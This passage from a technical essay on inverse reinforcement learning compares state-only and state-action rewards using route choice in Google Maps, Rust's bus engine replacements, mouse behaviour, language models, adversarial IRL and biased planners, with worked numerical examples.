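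If the drivers are inconsistent, even a perfect model would miss many trips. For a driver who takes the ring road on 56% of trips, the best single prediction is wrong 44% of the time. We therefore can't tell from the accuracy figures whether a state-only reward exists for these drivers. The turn features had also made the state-only restriction much milder.

### Two hundred million road segments

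*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) also applies the method, with 200 million states and 110 million training trips. Its model assigns a reward to each transition from one road segment to the next. Because a given turn always leads to the same segment, this is a state-action reward, and it can penalise a particular turn at a particular junction.

The researchers compared three kinds of reward. The linear one has 3,900 weights in its global version, and the neural network has 144,000. The third, which they call sparse, has a separate parameter for every transition on the map, 360 million in all, with a penalty that favours small values. In nine test cities, the maximum-entropy method gave these results for driving:

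| Reward | Trips predicted exactly | Average negative log-likelihood (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 45.2% | 4.44 |
| Neural network | 45.4% | 3.73 |
| Sparse | 49.2% | 26.75 |
| Neural network plus sparse | 50.1% | 2.89 |

The fastest route exactly matched the one taken on 40.3% of these trips, and a version with hand-tuned penalties for features such as U-turns and unpaved roads matched on 42.7%. The 16 to 24% improvement in the introduction is relative to the hand-tuned routes. Worldwide, the share of driving trips predicted exactly rose from 42.8% to 49.6%, a gain of about 7 percentage points, or 16%. The 24% is for mopeds and scooters in the nine cities.

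The sparse reward shows why one measure of fit isn't enough. It predicted the right route more often than the linear reward did, but it gave far lower probabilities to the routes people took. That might be acceptable for only recommending routes, but not for measuring how strongly travellers prefer one road to another, because in a noisy-planner model the strength of a preference depends on the odds of choosing one route over another.

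Changing the reward mattered more here than switching between noisy-planner models. With the largest reward, the Boltzmann-rational model predicted 49.9% of trips exactly and maximum entropy 50.1%. A hybrid that plans noisily for ten steps and perfectly after that reached 50.3%. The researchers suggest that people may plan similarly, considering many routes nearby and approximating the rest. But the gain over the next-best method is tiny, and they counted differences as significant at p < 0.122, a more lenient threshold than the usual 0.05.

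Some of the extra parameters corrected errors in the map rather than reflecting preferences. In Nottingham, the data marked a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate is never closed. The sparse model learned a large positive reward for that segment, which cancelled the penalty for entering private property. Interpreting this reward as a preference would wrongly suggest that drivers especially liked that segment.

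Another complication is that the recordings come from people who were using the app's navigation, so many were probably following a route that Google Maps had suggested. Like the driver who always follows the sat-nav, they may have preferred not to choose, and a reward fitted to their trips will partly reproduce the old recommendations. The researchers don't discuss this, though they acknowledge that the policy will learn some rewards that don't reflect users' true preferences.

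About half of all trips still differed somewhere from the predicted route. A state-only restriction can't be the cause, because the reward already depended on the action. Models trained in one region predicted worse in others, which suggests that preferences vary between regions, and they probably vary within regions too. The travel times were also static estimates from past traffic. Even 110 million trips may be too few for 360 million parameters, since each quiet road appears in very few trips.

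### Harold Zurcher's buses

In route choice, an analyst can often represent an action's effect in the next state, but this is much harder when the action itself costs money. In *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, Rust (1987) studied the decisions of Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Every month, he could keep a bus's engine or replace it with a rebuilt one at an average cost of about $8,000. Rust fitted his model to data from 104 buses, with mileage since the last engine replacement as the observed state.

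If x is the mileage, c(x) the monthly operating cost and RC the replacement cost, the payoffs are

R(x, keep) = −c(x)

R(x, replace) = −RC − c(0)

The new engine then starts from zero, and the month's driving adds the same random mileage as it would to any other engine.

No state-only reward can reproduce Zurcher's behaviour under either noisy-planner model, as the state x = 0 proves. Replacing an engine with no miles on it leads to the same future mileages as keeping it, so a state-only model must give the two choices equal probability, as with the ring road's two exits. It therefore predicts that Zurcher would replace a brand-new engine half the time, but the earliest replacement in the full records came at 82,400 miles.

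Neither more data nor fitting each type of bus separately would help a state-only model here. Penalising low mileage as a sign of a recent engine purchase would penalise a bus with a new engine whether Zurcher kept that engine or replaced it again. Adding "replaced this month" to the state would solve the problem, but only by making the action part of the state.

Rust's data also rule out the simplest optimal planner, even with the correct payoffs. If Zurcher had considered only mileage, the best policy would have been to replace every engine at the same mileage, but the actual replacements ranged from 82,400 to 387,300 miles. Rust therefore assumed that Zurcher also knew things that the records left out, such as a driver's report that a bus was running well or the fact that every service bay was full. He assumed that these unobserved costs and benefits followed a bell-shaped distribution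 called extreme value and were independent from month to month once mileage was known.

The resulting choice probabilities are those of the MCE model, but in Rust's interpretation Zurcher never randomises or makes a mistake. His choices look random only to an observer who lacks information he has.

A straight line for c(x) fitted well. Letting the cost take any value at each of 90 mileage levels did not improve the fit enough to reject the line. The test was fairly weak because the 8,156 monthly observations contained only 60 replacements.

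The estimates also explained why Zurcher replaced the engines of the newer buses 57,600 miles earlier on average, even though those engines cost about 25% more. According to the fitted model, he believed that the monthly running costs of the newer buses rose by nearly $4 for every 5,000 miles, compared with about $1.70 for the older ones.

Other tests gave evidence against the model. Under the model, last month's decision should not help to predict this month's once mileage is known, but for the newer buses it did (p = 0.004). Rust suspected that he had pooled buses that differed in ways he hadn't measured. The test found no clear problem in the older, more uniform group (p = 0.15). Here the poor fit points to pooling or missing features, since the reward could already depend on the action.

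### What economists fix in advance

Economists estimate payoffs for actions because many choices they study involve a payment or effort at the moment of choosing, and because they want to predict what people would do if the price changed. Rawat and Rust observe that a reward that ignores the action is rarely realistic in economics. But as an earlier section showed, a state-action reward leaves one free number per state even when the policy is known exactly. To remove this ambiguity, economists must make several assumptions before they look at the choices.

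Rust tested the discount factor by comparing a model in which Zurcher ignores the future (γ = 0) with one in which he cares about next month almost as much as the current one (γ = 0.9999). With a linear cost function, the patient model fitted better, and Rust concluded that the data "clearly reject" short-sightedness. The p-values were 0.029 for the newer buses and 0.053 for the older ones, which is weaker evidence than "clearly" suggests.

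The conclusion also depends on the assumption that cost changes linearly with mileage. When Rust let the cost take any value at each mileage, both discount factors gave the same log-likelihood for the newer buses, −110.832, so behaviour alone could not show whether Zurcher planned ahead.

Information from outside the choice data could help show whether Zurcher planned ahead. If he ignored the future, running costs would have to rise by about $126 a month for every 5,000 miles to explain his choices, but he told Rust that they rise very slowly. Rust also showed him several curves of how the chance of replacement changes with mileage and asked which best described his own decisions. He chose those that levelled off at 7 or 8% a month, as predicted by the models in which he planned ahead. Neither road study included questions like these for its demonstrators.

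Economists usually fix the demonstrator's beliefs too, by assuming that people know the true transition probabilities. Rust estimated how far the buses travelled each month and assumed that Zurcher expected the same. Without this assumption, a replacement that looks too early could mean either that Zurcher dreaded breakdowns or that he overestimated how far the bus would go.

The analyst also chooses the units of the reward, because behaviour alone doesn't determine the temperature. Rust knew what an engine cost in dollars, so he could convert his other estimates into dollars.

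Economists often choose an "anchor" action in every state and assume they know its payoff. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study of people who read serialised stories, in which the anchor is to stop reading, with an assumed payoff of zero. The payoff of reading another episode then follows from how often people continue.

Rawat and Rust warn that the anchor is "far from innocuous", because a wrong one can fit the behaviour perfectly. Suppose reading the last episode of a story is worth 1 point to a reader, but it is late and stopping to sleep is worth 3. At temperature 1, she reads the episode 12% of the time. An analyst who assumes that stopping is worth 0 infers a payoff of −2 for reading, which reproduces the 12% exactly. On a free afternoon, when stopping is worth 0, she would read it 73% of the time, but the analyst would still predict 12%.

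An anchor that is wrong by the same amount in every state does less harm, because adding a constant to every reward does not change any decision.

A simulation shows what the methods recover when all these assumptions are correct. econirl's *Bus engine replacement* (2026) uses a simplified version of Zurcher's problem in which a replacement costs 2 and each step of mileage adds 0.01 to the monthly cost. Rust's method and MCE both estimated 2.011 and 0.012, as expected, since they fit the same choice model. The older path-based maximum-entropy method did worse, with a total variation distance of 0.065 between its policy and the true one, compared with 0.0075 for the other two. Mileage increases at random in this problem, and the path formula gives too much weight to favourable chance outcomes, which probably contributed to the error.

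### Mice whose goals change

A fixed reward can also fail because the demonstrator's goals change during the recording. In one session, a mouse in a maze may look for water, explore and return to its shelter.

Suppose a mouse at a junction turns left towards water 90% of the time when thirsty and 10% after drinking, and spends half the session in each condition. Overall it turns left half the time. A fixed reward fitted to these choices shows no preference for water and has a log loss of 0.69 per choice, the same as guessing. A model that takes into account whether the mouse is thirsty has a log loss of 0.33.

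Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, developed a model for this kind of behaviour. It uses a few "goal maps", each of which gives every location a value. The reward at any moment is a weighted sum of these maps, and the weights drift smoothly over time. According to *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023), the goal-map model predicted animal behaviour better than any before it.

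But a goal map depends only on the animal's location, so the reward at each moment is still state-only. The improvement is evidence against a single fixed reward over locations, not against state-only rewards in general. If the state included thirst as well as location, a fixed state-only reward could make water valuable to a thirsty mouse and worthless to one that has just drunk. The simpler model may therefore fit poorly because its state is missing a feature.

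*Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning* replaces the smooth drift with sudden switches between a few rewards. One of its tests uses mice that choose between two options whose payoffs change over time. The changing payoffs make the cause of a switch harder to identify, because a mouse that has learned that the left option now pays better will change its choices without changing its goal. In a model that tracks only the reward, this learning can only appear as a change in the reward. Recording the recent payoffs would help separate the two explanations.

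*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) addresses part of this problem with SWIRL, a model that also switches between rewards but lets both the reward and the policy depend on what the animal did earlier. The paper cites experiments in which a mouse's next decision depended on its previous decisions and rewards as well as on what was in front of it. On real recordings of animals, SWIRL outperformed models without this dependence on history.

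This result again shows that the current location alone is not enough to explain the behaviour. A mouse that has just searched a corridor has good reason not to search it again, even if its goal is the same. An analyst could represent this with a fixed reward by including the recent path in the state, but the number of states would grow very quickly.

Pooling data from several animals can also make it look as if an animal's goal changed. If one mouse nearly always turns left and another nearly always turns right, a model with two rewards will fit their combined records much better than a model with one, even though neither mouse changed its goal. Fitting each animal separately would reveal this, but leaves less data for each fit.

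A better fit is also easier to achieve when the reward can change. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that ambiguity can then arise at every time step, so more rewards fit the same behaviour, and held-out predictions can't distinguish between them.

Measuring something other than behaviour can sometimes help to check inferred rewards. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses recordings of mice exploring an arena with no explicit rewards, while sensors measured dopamine, a brain chemical that carries reward-related signals. The rewards inferred from the movements had a correlation of about 0.3 with the dopamine levels. That accounts for only about 9% of the variation, and dopamine is not a direct measure of what a mouse wants. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) checks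 its inferred rewards by plotting them, which can only show whether they look plausible to a person.

### Language models as demonstrators

An analyst can get the exact probability of every reply from a language model, and the developers may know the reward they used in training. Neither is available in studies of people and mice. But a good fit to the text is even less informative for language models, because a state-only reward can reproduce almost any writer's text token by token.

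The behavioural model also has to include what the language model did before it was trained on the reward. In a common form of this training, an algorithm maximises the expected reward minus α times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from an earlier version of the model, the reference. If x is the prompt and y the reply, the best policy is

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(R(x,y)/α) / Z(x)

Solving for the reward gives

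R(x,y) = α log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + α log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every reply to a given prompt, so an analyst with access to both models and the value of α can recover the difference in reward between two such replies, but not between replies to different prompts.

An analyst who ignores the reference model can infer a preference with the wrong sign. Suppose the reference gives reply A 90% of the time and reply B 10%, and the reward for B is higher by 1. With α = 1, the trained model gives B about 23% of the time. An analyst who fits the ordinary MCE model, which starts from equal probabilities, infers that the reward for A is higher by 1.2. Dividing each reply's probability under the trained model by its probability under the reference gives the correct answer, because B became more frequent and A less.

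The formula assumes that training reached the optimum. If training stopped early, the formula still returns a reward that fits the trained model perfectly, but that reward will generally differ from the one the developers used. Predicting the model's replies to the same prompts would not reveal the error. A better check would be to express the recovered reward as a function of the text, use it to score pairs of replies to new prompts, and count how often it ranks them in the same order as the training reward does.

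## What richer models explain, and what they give up

When no state-only reward fits, an analyst can let the reward depend on the action too. Cao and colleagues' theorem shows that such a reward can perfectly fit any policy that takes every action with positive probability, so the fit is uninformative. It also leaves one number per state undetermined, and the choice of those numbers matters as soon as conditions change.

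Setting them all to zero at temperature 1 gives R(s,a) = log π(a|s). Every soft value is then zero too:

V_soft(s) = log Σ_b exp(log π(b|s) + γ × 0) = log 1 = 0

This holds for any transition probabilities, so an entropy-maximising planner with this reward repeats the old policy however the roads change. It predicts that the driver who takes the ring road on 56% of trips will still take it on 56% of trips after the city rebuilds the bridge.

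Using a few action features that apply in many places is a compromise. At the junction with the sat-nav, one number for the car parks and one for the difficult turn can fit any positive policy. If the driver reaches the same car parks from five such junctions, the same two numbers have to fit ten log-odds, so the fit tests the model. But the model also fails if some turns are harder than others.

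### Rewards that carry over to new conditions

Fu, Luo and Levine restrict the reward to states so that it will still work when the transitions change. Their method, which they present in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trains a learner against a classifier:

1. The learner acts with its current policy π.
2. The classifier learns to tell recorded steps from the learner's. It gives each step a probability D = exp f(s,a) / (exp f(s,a) + π(a|s)) of being the demonstrator's, and training adjusts the function f.
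3. The learner improves its policy using the reward log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f(s,a) − log π(a|s).
4. The process repeats from step 1.

Once the learner matches the demonstrator, the classifier can do no better than D = ½ on every step. That requires f(s,a) = log π(a|s), which is the copying reward again. Fu and colleagues therefore split f into two parts:

f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

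The function g is the learned reward, and h absorbs any potential shaping. Under the MCE model with deterministic transitions and a state-only reward, log π(a|s) equals R(s) + γV_soft(s′) − V_soft(s). So g can recover the true reward and h the soft value function, each up to a constant.

To show why shaping is harmful, they use an example in which two roads leave a junction. Road a leads to a place worth 1, road b leads to a place worth −1, and both places lead back to the junction. Rewarding the choice of road instead, with 1 for taking road a and −1 for taking road b, produces the same behaviour. If someone swaps the roads' destinations, a planner with the original reward for places switches to road b, while a planner with the reward for actions keeps taking road a and reaches the place worth −1 every time.

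According to Fu and colleagues' main theorem, a learned state-only reward equals the true one up to a constant, and so gives the right policy under any transitions. The theorem requires the true reward to be state-only, the learned reward to reproduce the demonstrator's policy, and all states to be linked. With random transitions, these conditions aren't quite enough. Suppose a world has only two states, and every action leads to either with probability ½. The states are linked under Fu and colleagues' definition, but behaviour reveals nothing about their rewards. Cao and colleagues' version excludes such cases by requiring actions to have sufficiently different effects.

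A companion theorem, which also assumes that the true reward is state-only, shows that only a state-only reward can give the right policy under all transitions. But if the driver really dislikes left turns, a penalty on left turns is correct in every city.

Fu and colleagues tested transfer by moving a wall in a maze and by disabling two legs of a simulated four-legged "ant". The scores are averages over five runs:

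| Method | Maze | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial IRL, state-only reward | −8.8 | 130 |
| Adversarial IRL, state-action reward | −31.2 | −41 |
| Earlier method that classifies whole paths, state-only reward | −41.8 | −43 |
| Copied policy | −29.9 | −59 |
| Training on the true reward | −8.5 | 316 |

The state-only reward worked nearly as well as the true reward in the maze. It was also the only learned reward that got the ant to move forwards, but the ant scored only 41% of what it scored with the true reward. The whole-path method also had a state-only reward and failed both tests, so restricting the reward to states doesn't help if the training itself works badly.

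Without any change in conditions, the state-only version scored 892 on the half-cheetah, compared with 1,840 for the state-action version and 1,811 for the demonstrator. On three other robots, the state-only version trailed by much less. Fu and colleagues don't explain the half-cheetah result. As in Qureshi and colleagues' tests, a missing penalty on motor force and unstable training may have contributed.

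### Goals that need memory

Some goals have no suitable reward even if the reward can depend on the action. Suppose a driver parks once in the morning and once in the evening, and wants to use each car park once a day. Write x₁ and y₁ for the morning rewards at X and Y, and x₂ and y₂ for the evening ones. If "X then Y" and "Y then X" are both optimal, neither can score less than "X twice":

x₁ + y₂ ≥ x₁ + x₂, so y₂ ≥ x₂

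y₁ + x₂ ≥ x₁ + x₂, so y₁ ≥ x₁

Comparing them with "Y twice" gives the opposite inequalities, so all four plans must tie. Abel and colleagues use an abstract version of this example and another in which the task is to cross a grid by always moving in the same direction.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the general rule that a reward determines a set of best actions in each state, and every policy that chooses only from those actions is optimal. If going north everywhere and going east everywhere are both optimal, so is any policy that goes north in some states and east in others. For the same reason, no reward makes an even mixture of rock, paper and scissors the only optimal policy.

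An IRL algorithm can miss such a goal entirely. Suppose a walker starts somewhere new each day, picks a direction at random and keeps to it for five steps. Away from the edges of the grid, the recorded walker moves in each direction 25% of the time at every location. A reward of zero everywhere reproduces those frequencies, but the resulting policy walks straight for five steps only once in 256 attempts.

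Abel and colleagues give an algorithm that takes an environment and a set of acceptable policies, and either returns a reward that makes exactly those policies optimal or reports that none exists. It solves a linear program that compares each acceptable policy with those that differ from it by a single action. They ran it on random sets of policies, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly all settings, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share of such sets grew as the policies within a set became more different.

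The usual fix is to add memory to the state. If the walker's state includes the last direction, a reward for repeating it explains the walker's behaviour. Abel and colleagues warn that rewards over whole histories become very hard to learn as the histories get longer. With 10 states and 4 actions, recording the current state and the last three steps gives up to 640,000 combinations. A reward machine is much smaller. It has a few modes, rules for switching between them when certain events happen, and a separate reward in each mode, so 10 states and three modes would give 30 combinations.

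To add history to a model, the analyst has to work out which past events matter. Adding history improved predictions in the mouse studies but didn't show whether an animal's goals or its knowledge had changed. If the state includes the entire history, a state-only reward can fit any policy that gives every action a positive probability, as it did for text.

### Planners with known biases

If the demonstrator's planning is at fault, the analyst can keep a simple reward and change the behavioural model. Many experiments suggest that people discount hyperbolically, weighting a reward t steps away by 1/(1 + kt) instead of γᵗ. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of a gym membership. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising −16, the benefits one step later 30, and going home 0. With k =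 1, someone deciding whether to join values the whole plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so they join. At the gym, they value exercising at −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they go home. An optimal planner with ordinary discounting would join and then go home only if paying for a membership were no worse than staying at home.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) distinguishes two kinds of hyperbolic planner. A naive planner expects to keep its current priorities, while a sophisticated one foresees that they will change. In the paper's example, a naive walker heading for a vegetarian café takes the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. A sophisticated walker with similar tastes takes a longer route to avoid temptation.

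Their algorithm uses Bayesian inference to estimate a walker's tastes, beliefs, discounting and noise together. In one test, the walker chose doughnuts in two episodes out of three, yet the algorithm gave a probability of 0.59 that the walker preferred the café. A model without hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for doughnuts. The 0.59 is close to even odds, but it rises if the analyst assumes from the start that heavy noise is less likely.

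The algorithm also allows for false beliefs. If the walker takes the longer route and the noodle shop on it is closed, they may have been avoiding doughnuts, or they may have wanted noodles without knowing the shop was closed. The algorithm keeps both explanations, which reflects the evidence better than picking one but leaves the walker's preference uncertain.

Evans and colleagues also showed the two doughnut-shop routes to 120 people who had already seen two episodes that suggested a preference for the café. They rated giving in to temptation and avoiding it as the best explanations. The ratings show that people find the model's explanations natural, but not that the explanations are correct, because there was no real walker whose reasons could be checked.

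Even an exactly correct hyperbolic model can leave the main question open. Suppose a noisy, naive planner at temperature 1 joins the gym 73% of the time and, after joining, exercises 27% of the time. Write b, e and f for the rewards of joining, exercising and the later benefits. The log-odds of the two choices give

b + max(e/2 + f/3, 0) = 1

e + f/2 = −1

The original rewards (−1, −16, 30) solve these equations, but so do (1, −1, 0), which describe someone who enjoys joining gyms, mildly dislikes exercise and gets no benefit from it. Judged from the start, the best plan includes exercise under the original rewards but not under the second set. With exponential discounting, the sign of e + γf would determine both decisions. Skalse and Abate conclude that, with any other kind of discounting, behaviour generally can't identify the correct optimal policy.

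Outside information can help here, as the price of an engine helped Rust. If the analyst knows that b = −1, only the original rewards solve the equations.

Another fix lets the temperature vary from state to state, which seems to suit the driver who is tired by the end of the ring road. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) multiplies the reward of each state by a measure of how rational the person is there. Only the product affects behaviour, so we can't tell the two factors apart using one person's recordings. Lerner's answer is to study several people who share a reward but have different weaknesses.

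A shared reward is not enough by itself, because doubling a state's reward and halving everyone's rationality there changes no prediction. The analyst also has to limit how rationality can vary, for example by making it depend on a few features. The formula doesn't quite describe the tired driver either, since it gives the ring road's own reward less weight instead of making the choice of exit more random. The evidence is also very thin. Lerner recovered the right parameters in a small gridworld from data the model had generated, but did not run the planned comparisons with human players of a cooking game.

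### Telling bias from preference

Analysts can only build in the biases they know about. It would be better to learn the biases and the reward together, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour alone can't separate them. They describe a demonstrator as a planner p, which turns any reward into a policy, together with a reward R. Many pairs produce the same policy. A driver who always parks at X may

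- plan well and like X
- plan as badly as possible and hate X
- follow a habit whatever the reward, and have no preferences at all
- look only one step ahead, and get a point for each action that the driver in fact takes.

More recordings, even from new environments, can't show whether a driver is maximising R or minimising −R, because both always produce the same behaviour. Without any assumption about the planner, every policy a machine could follow on the driver's behalf has a loss of at least half the largest possible under some reward that fits the driver's behaviour.

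Choosing the simplest explanation does not reliably rule out the habit explanation, the one that looks a single step ahead, or the perverse planner. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Running the planner on the reward generates the policy for any pair that fits, so describing the policy takes hardly any more code than describing the simplest pair. Turning the policy into either of the first two explanations takes only a few more lines, so both are about as simple as any that fit. The perverse planner needs only two more minus signs than the true explanation.

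They also argue that the true explanation is much more complex than the simplest ones, but this remains a conjecture. Their evidence includes how detailed real biases are. In one experiment, irrelevant numbers affected what people would pay for chocolate more than what they would pay for wine. The argument about minus signs doesn't depend on the conjecture, and it is enough to show that we can't use simplicity alone to distinguish what a person wants from what they want to avoid.

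Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that the problem is hopeless. People regularly agree about each other's goals and mistakes, so they must share some further assumptions. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to give an algorithm such assumptions. They assume that a person plans the same way in similar environments, and also either that the person is close to optimal or that the analyst knows the person's reward in some of the tasks.

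Assuming that the driver is close to optimal rules out the perverse planner, but not the habit or the points for each usual action, because the driver's policy is exactly optimal under the reward in either explanation. To rule those out, the analyst must also assume something about the reward, such as that it depends only on where trips end and isn't the same everywhere. The state-only restriction can therefore be useful even though it is sometimes false. If the analyst knows the reward in some tasks, such as a game with a fixed score, behaviour there gives more direct evidence about the planner. But the analyst still has to assume that people plan their own lives the way they play the game.

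Shah and colleagues represented the planner as a neural network whose layers imitate the Bellman equations. When some rewards were known, they trained the network on those tasks, then froze it and adjusted the unknown rewards until its policies matched the remaining recordings. When no rewards were known, they trained the network and the rewards together while keeping the planner close to optimal. Their simulated demonstrators included hyperbolic discounters and agents that misjudged probabilities or looked only a few steps ahead.

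Learning the planner could lead to better inferred rewards than assuming the wrong bias. But the network was only an approximate planner, and using it in place of an exact one worsened the results much more than learning the bias improved them, even when some rewards were known. Shah and colleagues recommend combining learning with what psychologists know about biases. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan's experiments in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* give this some support, since small errors in the model of the person did little harm.

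### Demonstrators who fall short by a known amount

In another approach, the analyst sets a limit on how much reward the demonstrator might be losing and keeps every reward function consistent with that limit, without describing the demonstrator's mistakes.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) requires one optimal demonstrator, plus others with a known limit on how much worse they do. In the paper's example, the optimal demonstrator chooses action 1 and another chooses action 2. The optimal choice shows that action 1 is at least as good as action 2, and the other demonstrator's limit shows how much better it can be. A second demonstrator is most informative when it behaves very differently from the optimal one but does nearly as well.

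Kim and colleagues do not assume that demonstrators are optimal. Each demonstrator has a limit on how much reward it loses compared with the best choice, and the analyst keeps the rewards that satisfy all the limits. Suppose two drivers share a state-only reward, and let d again be the reward at X minus the reward at Y. One driver always follows the sat-nav and loses at most 0.3 per trip. Following the sat-nav loses half the difference between the car parks' rewards, so d lies between −0.6 and 0.6. The other driver goes straight to X on 90% of trips and straight to Y on 10%, and loses at most 0.1 per trip. This driver loses 0.1 times the difference if X is better and 0.9 times the difference if Y is better, so d lies between −0.11 and 1. Together, the two limits narrow d to between −0.11 and 0.6, although neither driver is optimal unless d = 0.

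Kim and colleagues prove that enough varied demonstrators can exclude every seriously wrong reward, even if none of them is close to optimal. The limits must be correct, and some must be nearly exact, because a very loose limit excludes nothing. They also construct cases in which maximum-entropy IRL keeps a fixed error, even with a suitable temperature for each demonstrator, while their own method can make the error as small as they like.

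Even with a correct limit on the demonstrator's loss, an analyst who uses the wrong class of rewards can exclude the true one. The driver with the difficult turn loses about 0.35 per trip under the true reward, in which Y is better by 1. If the analyst uses this figure as the limit but considers only state-only rewards, d must lie between −0.58 and 0.88, which excludes the true value of −1. Kim and colleagues avoid this by allowing state-action rewards, so the set includes the true reward along with many more alternatives. The set also always includes a constant reward, so the analyst needs a further rule for choosing a reward from it.

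These sets are also hard to estimate. In *How to Scale Inverse RL to Large State Spaces?*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) prove that the number of observations needed grows at least in proportion to the number of states, even when the demonstrator is optimal and rewards and transitions are linear in known features. They also show that if the features can't separate the demonstrator's actions from the alternatives, the set may contain no linear reward except the one that is zero everywhere.

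Lazzati and colleagues instead measure how much the demonstrator would lose under each candidate reward. If someone always chooses a muffin over a cake, a reward that puts the cake ahead by 0.01 is almost compatible with that behaviour, though the exact set excludes it. If the linear structure holds, the amount of data their algorithm needs doesn't depend on the number of states. But a low loss isn't evidence of a preference, since any behaviour has zero loss under the zero reward.

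### Copying the policy

An analyst who only wants a machine to act like the demonstrator can avoid all these assumptions by not inferring a reward. Behavioural cloning can copy the driver who turns right 95% of the time, but it doesn't explain why the driver does so. Like adversarial IRL, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains a policy against a classifier, but it doesn't recover a reward function. In Fu and colleagues' tests where conditions did not change, GAIL did about as well as adversarial IRL with a state-action reward.

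The copied policy in the transfer table came from GAIL, and its scores show the main drawback of copying. In the maze, the policy kept to a path that the moved wall now blocked. But Piot and colleagues found that copying was not the worse choice in some of their altered environments.

A wrong reward can also do worse than a copy. Take once more the driver with the difficult turn, for whom Y is worth 1 more than X. Once the new traffic light has removed the turn's penalty, cars built from the old recordings behave as follows:

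| What the analyst learned | What the car does | Average value to the driver |
|---|---|---|
| State-only reward | Always drives straight to X | 0 |
| Copy of the old policy | Goes straight to X on 33% of trips, straight to Y on 12%, follows the sat-nav on 55% | 0.40 |
| Reward with a feature for the sat-nav | Always follows the sat-nav | 0.50 |
| Reward with a feature for the difficult turn | Always drives straight to Y | 1 |

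Both rewards with an action feature had fitted the old recordings perfectly.
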